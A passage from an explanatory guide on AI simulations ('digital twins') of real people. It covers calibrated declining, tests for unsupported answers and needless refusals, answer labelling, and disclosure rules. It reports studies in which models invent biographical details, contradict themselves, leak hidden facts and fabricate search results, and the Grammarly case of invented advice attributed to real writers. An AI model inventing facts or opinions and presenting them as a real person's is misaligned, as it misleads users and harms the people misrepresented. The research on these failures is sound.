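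### Reporting a distribution

A full distribution keeps information that a single guess or a refusal would discard. For Ana, a researcher might store "oppose 60%, favour 25%, don't know 15%" instead of "oppose". The agency can average such figures over all riders. An editor using the same file can apply an 80% threshold and leave Ana out because no answer reaches 80%, so neither has to use the other's value of c.

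There is some evidence that averaging a model's probabilities, instead of rounding each one to a single answer, improves estimates for groups, even though the same probabilities predicted individuals poorly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared simulated and human answers with a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Across the 14 decision models, single rounded answers scored between 0.22 and 0.41, while averaged probabilities scored between 0.04 and 0.16.

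But averaging only works if the probabilities are right on average. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) compared the probabilities from one decision model, Jev, with answers from American surveys conducted from 2017 to 2021. Jev was close on medical debt, predicting 32% where the survey found 30%, but it predicted that 57% of respondents would say men and women approach parenting similarly, and 33.5% did.

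The model made larger errors in smaller groups. Among women who said they had traditional values, 62% thought men and women had similar abilities at work, but the model predicted 20%. The test covered one version of Jev and 20 selected questions with two answer options, so other models may do better or worse. A model can give a reasonable probability for one person and still be wrong about the group if its errors are all in the same direction.

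A separate distribution for each question doesn't show which answers go together. If 40% of riders have credit-card debt and 30% have a car loan, anywhere from none to 30% could have both. One approach is to draw an answer to each question at random from its distribution, but this can make a simulated Ana distrust banks on one question and have great confidence in them on the next. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that separate draws made the overall mix of answers more realistic but weakened the match with human correlations in all 14 models, by more than half in seven.

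Another solution is to predict the answers in sequence, so that each one takes the earlier ones into account. Wu and Xiao tried this with groups of three questions and got mixed results. The model produced a different population in both cases where they reversed the order of the last two questions. They recommend comparing different orders and checking the combinations of answers that a study needs against those of real respondents.

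If a question has already appeared in a public survey, the survey may be a better source than simulated twins for the distribution of a group's answers. Park and colleagues compared answer distributions on 132 questions. About 7% of the answers in the 2022 General Social Survey would have to change to match the distribution of their participants' answers, compared with about 11% for twins built from interviews and survey answers. The twins were still much better at predicting individuals' answers.

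## Making a model notice when the record runs out

A threshold for answering has no effect if the twin answers every question. Before Ana's twin can decline a question about the death penalty, the system has to detect that her interview doesn't cover it. The builder can try an instruction in the prompt, a search through the record, further training, or a separate program that controls what the model receives. Most tests of these methods used game characters, historical figures or trivia questions, so they apply to twins of real people only by analogy.

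### Instructions in the prompt

With the template that Peng and colleagues used, a model effectively can't leave a question unanswered, because their software queries it again when an answer is missing. Di Cursi and colleagues had models fill in a personality questionnaire from a person's Facebook posts and allowed them to decline questions. The prompt offered five answers from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly", plus "NA", which the model was to choose if the posts were too short, irrelevant or uninformative for a reliable answer.

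Permission to answer NA may not change much by itself. In another condition, the models received the questionnaire without any posts and were told to answer NA if they didn't know how to answer. They still answered enough items for the researchers to score all five personality traits. The test is imperfect because the prompt asked the model about itself and the paper gives no count of NA answers in either condition.

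A stricter prompt appears in *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a prototype that builds a 22-part profile of a user from conversation, including age, occupation and personality. The prompt tells the model to return "null" for a field when the evidence is insufficient, and to rate its confidence from 0 (no evidence) to 1 (strong evidence).

The empty field is important because the system updates a profile by averaging each new estimate with the old one, weighting each by 1 ÷ variance. The variance of a new estimate is 1 minus the model's confidence. Suppose Ana's profile puts her extraversion at 0.3, with a variance of 0.1, and the model then guesses 0.8 with a confidence of 0. The old value has a weight of 10 and the guess a weight of 1, so the profile moves to about 0.35. Ten such guesses would move it to 0.55, although none had any evidence behind it. If the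 model returned null each time instead, the profile would stay at 0.3.

A prompt can also require an answer but include rules for handling what the record leaves out. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, had twins predict whether people would buy products such as fruit juice and chicken wings. Under their rules, silence in the record does not establish whether someone owns a pet, drinks alcohol or has a medical need. With these rules and seven relevant survey answers per person, a small model matched 62.3% of purchase decisions in one survey round and 62.6% in another, compared with 57.3% and 55.8% when it had the full survey transcript and no such rules. The researchers changed the evidence and the rules together, so the rule about silence may have contributed little of the gain. It still addresses a real error, such as concluding that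 Ana has no car because she never mentioned one.

### Answering only from stored evidence

Truss (2026), in *PersonaCite*, describes a research prototype that lets designers interview simulated customers. It works in six steps.

1. The system imports what customers have posted on social media and elsewhere, including images and video transcripts.
2. A model sorts this material into topics and derives personas from it.
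3. When a designer asks a question, the system searches for relevant posts.
4. The model answers in the persona's voice, but may claim only what those posts support.
5. If the posts don't support an answer, the persona declines and explains which topics the data covers.
6. A summary after the conversation links each claim to the posts behind it.

Fourteen specialists in design, user research, product management and AI strategy tried versions of the system over three months. They valued the citations and the notices that evidence was missing, and also asked for confidence scores. They were still wary of answers that went slightly beyond the evidence. Truss did not check the answers against what real customers think, so the study gives no figure for how often the persona kept to its evidence or declined when it should have.

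The participants' favourite feature, showing a persona an unbuilt design and asking for its reaction, also fits poorly with the rule in step 4. No customer can have posted about such a design, so the persona must either decline or extrapolate from posts about something else. Ana's twin would have the same difficulty with driverless buses. It could correctly cite her anger about the route cuts and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

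PersonaCite's personas also combine many customers. A twin of one person has a much smaller record to search, so it will run out of evidence sooner.

### When the search finds nothing

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when a search tool reports failure instead of returning its closest matches. They ran each of 557 trivia questions twice, first on a complete collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and then on a version that could not supply the answer. To make that version, they removed every passage from the articles that held the answer, along with any other passage that contained it.

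Instead of irrelevant passages, the tool could return a short message that it had found no reliable results and that the collection might not contain the information. The researchers compared this with instructing the model in the system prompt to answer "unknown" when it had no supporting evidence. The table shows how often the models declined to answer the unanswerable questions.

| Models | Ordinary search | Instruction in the prompt | Search tool reports failure |
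|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 32% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1% | 17% | 3% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | – | 1% |

For the first three models, the message cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. It hardly affected the two strongest models, which answered from memory. They were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions without seeing a passage that contained the answer, and gave wrong or hedged answers to most of the rest. Search-R1, a small model whose training rewarded only correct answers, made up search results in its reasoning for 72% of the wrong answers it gave after a refusal.

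The wording of the message strongly affected how often Haiku declined. It declined 28% of the time with ordinary search, 50% when the tool returned only a code for "no result", and 57% when the tool explained the failure. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised this to 81%. A low-confidence warning above the usual passages had almost no effect (29%).

Answering from memory is sensible for trivia, because the answer is often in the training data, but it is much riskier when the model simulates a private person. No training data describes the funeral of Ana's father, so any account of it from memory would be fiction. Public figures are a harder case, because the model may have learned from real interviews that the builder never put in the record. Answers drawn from those interviews may be right, but the twin can't cite a passage for them, and a reviewer can't tell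 them from inventions.

These results also assume that the tool always detects when the answer is missing. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several realistic detectors. One used only the search engine's relevance scores, with refusals of answerable questions limited to about 5%. It caught 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A language model that judged each passage caught 61% and 71%, but also made the tool refuse 28% and 36% of the answerable questions.

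### Teaching a model ignorance

Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to train ignorance into a model. In *Character-LLM*, they trained separate copies of a small model to play nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Voldemort. They used GPT-3.5 to turn each figure's Wikipedia page into 1,400 to 2,200 scenes with dialogue and inner thoughts. They also added fewer than 100 "protective" scenes per character, in which someone keeps asking about things the character could not know and the character reacts with confusion.

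The researchers then asked the simulated Beethoven to write a sorting program in Python. The copy trained without protective scenes answered, while the copy trained with them said it did not understand and asked for an explanation. The evidence for this effect consists mainly of such examples.

The same training that taught the model to act baffled by Python also taught it to invent biographical details. GPT-3.5 had to fill the training scenes with details that Wikipedia does not contain, and the trained Beethoven model made up details too. When asked about Beethoven's parents, it said that his mother had worked as a seamstress in Vienna during his early years there. She died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna.

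Later tests found that role-playing models often fail to notice when a question is outside a character's knowledge. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, wrote 990 questions for the same nine characters. Half contained a false detail that the character could have corrected, and half referred to something the character couldn't have known about. For example, one asked Martin Luther King whether his father created the Python language.

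None of the 21 models responded appropriately to more than 65% of the questions beyond a character's knowledge. Nineteen did worst on those about the character's attitudes. GPT-4o responded appropriately to 52% of the questions overall, but only 24% of those about attitudes. All of these models are now old, but the pattern is a bad sign for twins, whose users mostly want opinions.

For out-of-reach questions, examples in the prompt helped more than facts did. GPT-3.5 reacted suitably to 25% of these questions by default, 28% with relevant Wikipedia passages, 61% with four worked examples of good replies, and 82% with both. For questions with a false detail about the character's life, the passages helped more (24% by default, 47% with passages, 26% with examples). Supplying facts and showing the model how to react to a gap seem to be separate problems, so a builder should include both passages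 and examples in the prompt.

Both studies reward models for not understanding things their character could not have known about, which twins of real people seldom need to do. Beethoven could not have known about Python, so "I don't understand" is a faithful answer. But Ana does know how she felt at her father's funeral, so her twin's training examples should show it saying that the interview does not cover the subject.

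### Keeping information out of the prompt

A model can also receive too much information, because the software behind a game or simulation often gives it a full account of the scene, including things the character cannot see or hear. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models keep such information out of the character's replies. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion then asks what the mechanics said.

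The test used 480 scenes, each in two versions that differed only in the hidden fact. In the second version the mechanics might mention a different object and place. The score subtracts lucky guesses:

net use = share of replies that name their own version's fact − share that name the other version's fact

A model that guesses without using the hidden fact names both equally often and scores zero. Eleven open-weight models scored 67 points when the character could not understand the speech and 72 when they could not hear it.

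When asked directly, ten of the eleven models correctly identified what the character could understand in at least 87% of scenes, but the leak was just as large in the scenes they got right. One reply contained both the limit and the leak: "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying." It then mentioned the parking lot where the envelope was.

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked in the main test. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 26 points when the prompt only listed the character's languages, and 3 points with more reasoning. But how much a model leaked also depended on the prompt's format. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points when Zhang used a second format, which changed the system prompt, the character description, the layout of the scene data and the question. For Gemma-4-31B, one of the open models, changing the layout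 alone raised the score from 0 to 62.

The leak fell by about 20 points when the open models were told that the character knew only what it could perceive and understand, but they also became less likely to use information the character did have. Prompting the model to first list what the character could perceive cut the leak by 65% on average, but this failed when the model included the hidden fact in the list.

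The successful method removed the information before the model saw it. The software replaced each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Average net use across four kinds of hidden information fell from 61 points to zero, and the models used permitted information as often as before.

An e-mail archive may contain messages that the source person never opened, or notes that a relative added after the person's death. If the builder doesn't want the twin to draw on these items, leaving them out is safer than labelling them and relying on the model to ignore them. To leave them out, the software needs data on which items the person saw.

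The remedy cannot stop a twin from guessing Ana's view of the death penalty, because the prompt contains no passage on the subject to remove. The guess comes from what the model learned in training about the opinions of people like Ana, which is stored in the same weights that let it write English. Zhang's hidden facts were arbitrary, so without the mechanics' sentence a model has no more reason to name the warehouse than the basement. Opinions are much easier to guess, and Peng and colleagues' predictions were almost as accurate without any personal information.

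Removing Ana's age and old job from the prompt would not help either. The model would fall back on what people in general think, and it would lose facts it needs for sound inferences. Applying Zhang's principle to the question instead is more promising. A separate program first sorts the question by whether its answer is stated in the record, implied by it or absent, and passes it to the twin only if the record supports an answer. This keeps the twin from answering the questions that the program holds back, though the program can still sort some questions wrongly.

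### How inventions build on each other

One invented detail can lead to many more in a long conversation. Each reply becomes part of the text the model continues, so a made-up job in the third answer makes a made-up employer more likely in the fourth.

*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a method modelled on police interrogation. A language model asked each simulated person 10 questions about basic facts such as birth year and occupation, then 40 follow-ups that built on earlier replies, and finally repeated the first 10. The researchers tested eight groups of ten simulated people and gave 63 real people the same interview.

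Real people contradicted something they had already said in about 6% of their replies after the first usable answer. For simulated public figures on Character.ai, a commercial chat service, the rate was 25%. Some contradictions appeared only across three replies. For example, one simulated person gave a spouse's full name, later said that this spouse died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the year of their marriage.

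In a smaller experiment, the questioner asked about a single subject, such as the person's work, for the whole session. The Character.ai persona kept answering but contradicted itself more. Kim and colleagues infer that it was improvising details missing from its profile and not repeating them consistently. They tested only one persona from each group. In the main experiment, consistency declined only slightly in most cases as sessions grew longer, so persistent questions about a thin part of the record may reduce consistency more than length alone.

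The study's scoring would mislead a builder who wants a twin to decline. Its measure of internal consistency combines the share of replies without contradictions with the share that give a substantive answer:

internal consistency = 2 × (no contradiction × substantive) ÷ (no contradiction + substantive)

"I don't know" counts as a failure to answer. Twins from the Twin-2K-500 dataset contradicted themselves in only 2% of replies, but they gave a substantive answer in 38% of turns and scored 0.53, compared with 0.77 for the Character.ai personas. Some of the twins' unhelpful replies were irrelevant to the question, so their low score is partly deserved. But a twin that correctly declined every question outside its record would also lose marks.

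Checking for contradictions also misses consistent inventions. A twin that makes up one employer for Ana and repeats it every time will pass. A safer design checks every new question against the original record and never treats the twin's earlier replies as evidence. Lin and colleagues describe the opposite, a loop in which a twin's simulated conversations supply new evidence for its profile. An invention could then enter the profile and later be mistaken for a fact about the person.

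### Testing for both failures

A twin can fail by answering without support or by declining when the record has the answer. Fixing one failure tends to worsen the other, so a test has to measure both. Chandradevan and colleagues' paired design is easy to adapt for this. The tester picks questions that the record answers, asks each one with the full record, then deletes the supporting passages and asks again. The twin should answer the first time and decline the second.

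The table gives invented results for three versions of Ana's twin on 50 such questions.

| Version | Full record: right | Full record: wrong | Full record: declined | Passages deleted: answered | Passages deleted: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 22 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 47 |
| C | 42 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 40 |

Version A never declines. Version B answers without support only 6% of the time (3 of 50), but declines 56% of the questions it could have answered. Version C's rates are 20% and 12%.

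Whether B or C is better depends on the questions users ask. If the record states or implies the answers to 41% of them, as in Park and colleagues' interviews, B will give about 4 unsupported answers per 100 questions and needlessly decline 23, while C will give about 12 and needlessly decline 5. B is then better only if one unsupported answer does more harm than about two needless refusals. A single overall score would not show this tradeoff, and a twin that declined every question would behave correctly on 59 of the 100.

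The tester should not count an unsupported answer as a success, even if it is right. A correct answer that Ana distrusts banks is a lucky guess if the tester has deleted every passage about banks. If the twin is allowed to extrapolate, the tester should record answers marked as inferences separately.

The tester has to delete passages carefully because people repeat themselves. Ana may mention her distrust of banks once when asked about money and again in a story about her mortgage. The tester can also make a third version of the record, changing these passages so that Ana trusts banks. A twin that uses the record should then change its answer. If it doesn't, either the tester missed a passage or the twin is answering from general knowledge.

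The tester should ask the same questions in several prompt formats, because Zhang's results show that a model can behave well in one format and badly in another. Some questions should contain a false premise. For example, the tester could ask Ana's twin why she has always trusted her bank. The tester should also repeat part of the test late in a long conversation, after several follow-ups about something the record barely covers, and check that the twin still declines the questions it declined at the start.

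## Wording and labelling an inferred answer

Suppose the software has found nothing about driverless buses in Ana's interview, and the builder has decided to let the twin guess. The builder still has to choose how to word the guess, because small differences can leave a reader thinking that Ana said something, that she would probably say it, or that nobody knows what she thinks.

### Four ways to word the answer

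The last column of this table is a judgement about ordinary readers, not an experimental result.

| Wording | Example | What a reader is likely to believe |
|---|---|---|
| First person | "I'm against driverless buses. They'd put drivers out of work." | Ana holds this view, for this reason, and has probably said so |
| Third person | "Ana would probably oppose driverless buses." | Somebody has estimated Ana's view, for reasons the reader can't see |
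| Third person with the basis | "Ana did not discuss driverless buses in her interview. As a former driver she would probably oppose them, though her anger about cuts to her old route might lead her to welcome a cheaper service." | Nobody has asked Ana, and the reader can judge how good the guess is |
| Silent record | "The software found nothing about driverless buses in Ana's interview." | The interview doesn't answer the question |

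The first-person answer contains two guesses, because it gives Ana a motive as well as an opinion. If there is a 67% chance that she opposes the buses, and a 60% chance that jobs are her main reason if she does, the whole reply has a 40% chance of being right (0.67 × 0.60). Yet the added reason makes the reply sound more like something she said.

Adding "probably" to a first-person answer doesn't solve the problem, because "I'd probably be against them" makes Ana sound undecided when the uncertainty is the model's. "I don't know" misleads in the same way.

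In the third person, "would oppose" is safer than "opposes", because Ana may not have an opinion yet. A builder with good test results can replace "probably" with a figure, such as "about two chances in three". The figure should come from how often the twin has been right on similar questions, since a precise number makes a badly calibrated guess look more reliable than it is.

An answer that cites its basis, as Truss's PersonaCite does with customers' posts, should include the evidence on both sides. If it mentions only Ana's old job, the guess will look stronger than it is. Sometimes the only basis is demographic. For a question about the death penalty, an accurate answer would say, "Nothing in Ana's interview bears on this. The guess comes from how people of her age and background tend to answer." Annoni and colleagues give a similar example about the philosopher Derek Parfit, who loved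 photography. A model might correctly predict this only because many people like him enjoy taking photographs.

When a search of Ana's record turns up nothing on driverless buses, "The software found nothing" is an accurate way to report the gap. "Ana never mentioned driverless buses" would be false if the software missed a passage, and "Ana has no opinion on driverless buses" is a claim about Ana that the record can't support.

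People also copy answers and pass them on. A small "AI estimate" badge next to a first-person reply disappears when someone pastes the reply into an e-mail. The wording "Ana would probably oppose driverless buses" includes the warning in the sentence itself, so removing it takes deliberate editing.

### What is known about readers' reactions

There is little direct evidence on whether people attribute a simulation's words to the person it simulates, or on whether labels change this. Annoni and colleagues call for research on how different labels affect users' attitudes. They describe two experiments that provide indirect evidence.

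In one experiment, Schwitzgebel and colleagues put ten philosophical questions to Daniel Dennett and collected four answers to each from a model trained on his writings. Annoni and colleagues report that experts on Dennett and readers of a philosophy blog could tell the real answers from the model's. But these people knew they were looking for imitations and had several answers to compare. Ana's neighbour has neither advantage when reading a single reply under Ana's name. The experiment tested whether people could recognise an imitation, not whether they would believe that Dennett held the views in it.

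In the other experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people who read about crime described as a "virus" favoured social reform, while those who read about it as a "predator" preferred tougher enforcement. So a single word can change how people respond to a subject. They did not test whether the word "twin" makes people more likely to believe a simulated answer.

A builder can test the wordings more directly by showing each of the four to a separate group of 200 people and asking them the next day whether Ana has said she opposes driverless buses. The correct answer is no. With groups of this size, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points between two wordings could easily be due to chance. The builder should also ask whether Ana has said she distrusts banks, because a label that makes readers doubt everything would tend to lead them to answer the first question correctly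 and this one incorrectly.

### Whether to call it a twin

Annoni and colleagues object to the term "digital twin" itself. They accept that a twin need not be the same person or an exact copy, but they argue that the word implies a strong similarity, which people could understand in three ways:

- The model's answers closely resemble the person's.
- The model also has access to the facts and memories that make up the person's identity, and behaves consistently at work, at home and among friends.
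- The model also has experiences similar to the person's.

They conclude that current systems meet none of these standards, so the name overstates what the technology can do. They are most concerned about people who are grieving or who have to make medical decisions for a relative, because these people may defer to a simulation even when they have relevant information that it lacks.

Under the least demanding standard, Annoni and colleagues would count a twin's answers as similar enough if people who know the person could plausibly recognise them as that person's. Meeting this standard would not make the twin's guesses safe to attribute to the person. Ana's friends might well think that "they'd put drivers out of work" sounds like her, even if she is in favour of the buses. A clear label therefore becomes more important as the imitation improves.

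Annoni and colleagues consider several other names. They think "AI Simulated Mind", which Voinea and colleagues proposed, still suggests too much psychological likeness. They see more promise in "role-playing system", which compares the model to an actor, and "linguistic pattern engine", which may suit doctors and lawyers better than the general public. They don't settle on any of these.

In technical writing the old term, "twin", probably does little harm, since researchers such as Kinzinger and Hartmann define a twin as an incomplete representation. For a public product, "AI simulation of Ana" is clearer. But users can't tell from any name for the whole system that its answer about banks comes from Ana's interview and its answer about buses doesn't.

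### Three facts to disclose

A reader of the twin's answer may need to know that an AI produced it, whether Ana authorised it, and whether this particular answer is inferred. A full notice might read:

"This is an AI simulation of Ana. She agreed to its creation but has not checked its answers. Nobody asked her about driverless buses, so this answer is a guess."

Leaving out any of these sentences can mislead. Someone who knows they are talking to an AI can still think it is repeating what Ana said. Her permission doesn't prevent this misunderstanding. For example, a chief executive can approve a public stand-in that then invents a position on a merger the executive has never discussed.

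Ana's authorisation may cover an interview, a simulation based on it, or the publication of one specific answer. If she agreed only to the interview, she may not expect a company to build a simulation from it. If she confirms the guess about driverless buses, the builder should change the notice to "Ana has confirmed this answer".

### Codes for survey and market research

In June 2026, members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters and survey researchers, amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) to cover simulated respondents. The code defines "participants" and "respondents" as human beings whose behaviour, attitudes or other characteristics researchers measure. Answers from digital twins and other generated responses do not count as participants. Researchers who include them in a study of public opinion must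 label them as AI-generated.

AAPOR's March draft also barred researchers from using words such as "poll" and "survey" for data created through AI, and the final text keeps this rule unchanged. The stated reason is that these words imply that human respondents are the primary source of the data. A transport agency that simulates a thousand riders should therefore not announce "a poll of 1,000 digital twins". The draft defined only "participants" as human. The final version added "respondents" and replaced "silicon samples" and "synthetic samples" with "silicon responses" and "synthetic responses".

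The rule is less clear for a study that combines 900 people with 100 twins. AAPOR (2026) told members in a summary of the proposals that "survey" should not describe AI-generated data "alone", which suggests researchers may use the word for a mixed study, but the Code itself doesn't include "alone". Either way, researchers must make clear that some cases are not human, report the number of human responses, and explain how they generated the others. They must also describe what the AI did and how people checked its work.

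The reasoning behind these rules appears in an AAPOR task force report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) describe a generated response as an approximation of what a person might say rather than a direct observation of what someone did say. They prefer "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples" because nobody has drawn a sample. They also advise against reporting the number of AI instances, which depends on technical details such as repeated attempts and indicates little about data quality.

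Their example disclosure statement, for an imaginary study with 500 synthetic responses, gives the date, the population the responses were meant to represent, and the kind of information used to create them. It explains that synthetic responses can't have a margin of error and warns that the method may introduce bias. For a study using twins of real people, researchers could usefully add how often the twins' answers on a test matched those people's answers.

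Rothschild and colleagues expect digital twins to make the distinction between human and AI responses less clear. They note that people could use "digital clones" trained on their own writing to fill in surveys, with or without checking the answers. If someone reads and corrects every answer, the answers are much closer to ordinary survey responses than if she never looks at them.

Courtright's *Code in Action* applies the ethical code of the Insights Association, an American market research trade body, to synthetic data. Reports should make clear whether findings come from people, from synthetic participants or digital twins, or from both. Researchers should not treat generated answers as equivalent to human ones without validation. Courtright also warns that building a simulation from someone's data may be a material change from the purpose they agreed to, in which case the original consent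 may not cover it.

Neither body asks researchers to mark which of a twin's answers are inferred. AAPOR's rules separate Ana's transcript from everything the twin produces, including its reply that she distrusts banks. This is sensible for opinion research, where the transcript is the observation and the reply is only a copy of it. It is less helpful to someone using the twin to learn about Ana, who needs to know which replies her own words support.

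Citing those words can reveal who the participant is. AAPOR requires researchers to get participants' permission before disclosing information that could identify them. In a small town, "a retired bus driver who was angry about cuts to her old route" may be enough to identify Ana. A study that promised her anonymity may have to describe the basis for the answer more vaguely ("the interview contains related remarks about public transport") and let an independent reviewer check the full passage.

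### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier. It postponed the act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but left one narrow exception to the transparency rules, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The exception, which has now ended, gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

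How the article applies to a simulated person depends on the form of the output and where it appears. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover several relevant cases.

- **Ana's twin answers questions in a chat.** The company that provides the system must make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions is not enough.
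- **Ana answers some messages herself.** The messages that the AI generates need a disclosure unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them.
- **The twin speaks with a copy of Ana's voice.** A realistic imitation of a person in audio, images or video can be a "deep fake", which an organisation using it professionally must label. One of the Commission's examples is a lifelike avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees. Text alone is never a deep fake.
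- **A newsletter prints the twin's reply.** AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest needs a label, and a reply about local buses would probably qualify. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility.
- **Researchers use the twin only in a scientific study.** The act does not cover systems developed and used solely for research, but the exemption ends if somebody also uses the system or its output for another purpose.

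The exception for edited text could remove the label from the answers that most need one. However, the Commission expects a review to at least check the facts, and the obvious way to check a guess about Ana's opinion is to ask her. Correcting only the grammar would not meet the standard. Even after a proper review, the laws on defamation and on the use of people's names would still apply.

In all these cases, the required notice is that the conversation or content is artificial. A company can tell users that "Ana" is an AI, add the required technical marks, and still let it present an invented opinion the same way it presents a quotation from the real person's interview.

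The closest the guidelines come to requiring disclosure of authorisation is a rule that AI agents must reveal that they are artificial and whom they act for. That may not be the person whose name they use. If a bus company runs Ana's twin to answer passengers, the twin acts for the company. Knowing this would help passengers judge a reply in favour of driverless buses, but it would not tell them whether Ana had agreed to any of it.

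### Role-play rules from AI companies

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, so lines in a role-play that the user has set up do not count as lies. Claude should still never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. By default, the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told the assistant not to mislead users, but users could override this with explicit instructions.

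These rules work well for a fictional pirate, because his answers cannot mislead the user about a real person. But a conversation with Ana's twin can be both a role-play and a request for information. When a user asks what she thinks of driverless buses, "I'm against them" may be a line in a performance, but the user may also take it as a report of a real woman's opinion. A rule that depends on whether an assertion is sincere does not settle whether this answer is a performance or a report.

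A builder can remove some of this ambiguity by deciding when the twin must step out of the role. The twin should always answer questions such as "Did Ana really say that?" and "How do you know?" in the third person, after checking the record again. The Commission has a similar rule that requires AI systems to disclose their identity when a user asks about it or seems likely to be confused. Extending the rule to the source of an answer would help users who think to ask, but not those who never suspect that the twin is guessing.

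### Labelling every answer

Labelling each inferred answer shows the user which answers are guesses, which a notice at the start of a conversation can't do. Users may also forget the notice, and anyone who sees only a screenshot of an answer won't have seen it.

Frequent labels interrupt the simulation. A manager rehearsing a difficult conversation with a simulated colleague needs the colleague to stay in character, and a researcher testing a sales pitch may want an uninterrupted exchange. Users may also stop noticing the labels. The Commission warns of this "banner blindness" and considers one prominent notice that the user is dealing with an AI enough in most cases. It expects reminders in riskier cases, such as health advice or conversations in which users may become emotionally attached to the system. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* describes a similar tension for agents, which the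 rules may require to identify themselves again at key stages, even though the repetition can frustrate customers.

These concerns apply to notices that repeat the same information. Readers learn something new from each label if it appears on only some answers, but not if it appears on nearly all of them. In the interviews Park and colleagues examined, participants had stated the answers to only about 10% of the survey questions. A twin that answered the whole survey would therefore have to label about nine in ten answers as inferred or unsupported, and users would probably soon stop reading the labels.

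With a record like that, it makes more sense to mark the few answers that come from it. The opening notice could explain that answers with a dated quotation come from Ana's interview and that all the others are guesses. When a user asks about banks, the twin would show Ana's words next to its reply. The reply about driverless buses would have no quotation, and the user could open a note explaining the basis for the guess. This keeps most of the conversation free of labels, but users have to remember what a missing quotation means. A twin of an author with forty books might answer mostly from the record, in which case labelling the guesses would be simpler.

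The builder can also make labels more prominent when a mistake could do more harm. A guess about Ana's favourite biscuit needs a less prominent label than one about how she would vote. Whatever label appears on screen, the software can add a full one whenever someone copies, shares or exports an answer, because the next reader will not have seen the opening notice. The exported reply could read: "This is an AI simulation of Ana, based on one interview. The interview does not cover driverless buses. The best guess is that she would oppose them."

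## Harm and liability when invented views are attributed to real people

Ana is invented, so her twin's mistakes hurt nobody. But companies have also attributed generated words to real people, some of whom found out from a news article. In at least one case, a simulated grandmother described a day her granddaughter could not remember.

### Advice from writers who never gave it

In August 2025, the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, a feature for paying customers that placed comments beside passages of their drafts under the names of well-known people. One of them was the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, who sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in March 2026.

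Her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), describes what customers saw. They read that the software was "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Notes such as "Sharpen the opening" appeared under her name. Clicking a note opened a longer suggestion, described as inspired by her, and customers could press a button to insert sample text into their draft.

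Superhuman had not asked Angwin for permission, and the complaint alleges that it had not asked hundreds of others either. The names included Stephen King and, according to the Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*, the astronomer Carl Sagan, who died in 1996.

The record behind the comments was the named people's published work, or what a language model had learned from it. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026), Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, wrote that the tool used publicly available information from other companies' language models. Published articles show how Angwin writes but rarely show what she would tell a stranger to change in a draft. Almost any editor might say "Sharpen the opening", so her name mainly added authority to the advice.

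The Authors Guild reports that a comment under Angwin's name advised a customer to add an anecdote about a fictional person. Angwin called this "a deception that could end my career as a journalist". She had never reviewed that draft, but her 25 years of investigative reporting are strong evidence that she would reject the advice.

The complaint describes two kinds of victim, Angwin and the customers. Angwin lost control over the commercial use of her name and received no payment for it. Customers may have believed she had some part in the advice, and one who got a bad grade after following it might blame her.

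Superhuman disabled the feature on 11 March, the day Angwin filed the suit. Mehrotra apologised and acknowledged the experts' concern that the tool "misrepresented their voices". He said in a statement to Gizmodo that the company had announced the removal before the filing, that few people had used the feature, and that the legal claims were "without merit" (*Grammarly Allegedly 'Misappropriated' Names of Journalists, Says Class Action Suit*).

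The company has also argued that it described the suggestions as inspired by the experts' work and never claimed that they took part. This wording is a weak disclaimer. Customers saw it only after clicking on a comment, and the earlier message about finding experts to review their piece implied that experts would take part. The wording also didn't make clear that Angwin had never seen the draft.

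John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, called the company's argument "garbage". He had made his own chatbot for Rebind, which sells guided reading. He recorded 30 hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden*, and he says the software quotes the recordings word for word, with attribution. The chatbot can therefore give Kaag's views only on matters he discussed.

Angwin's suit is a proposed class action on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the feature used without consent. It is before Judge John G. Koeltl in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), lists only the March filing, and no later ruling has been found. The complaint's claims therefore remain allegations.

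### A clone that its source person had approved

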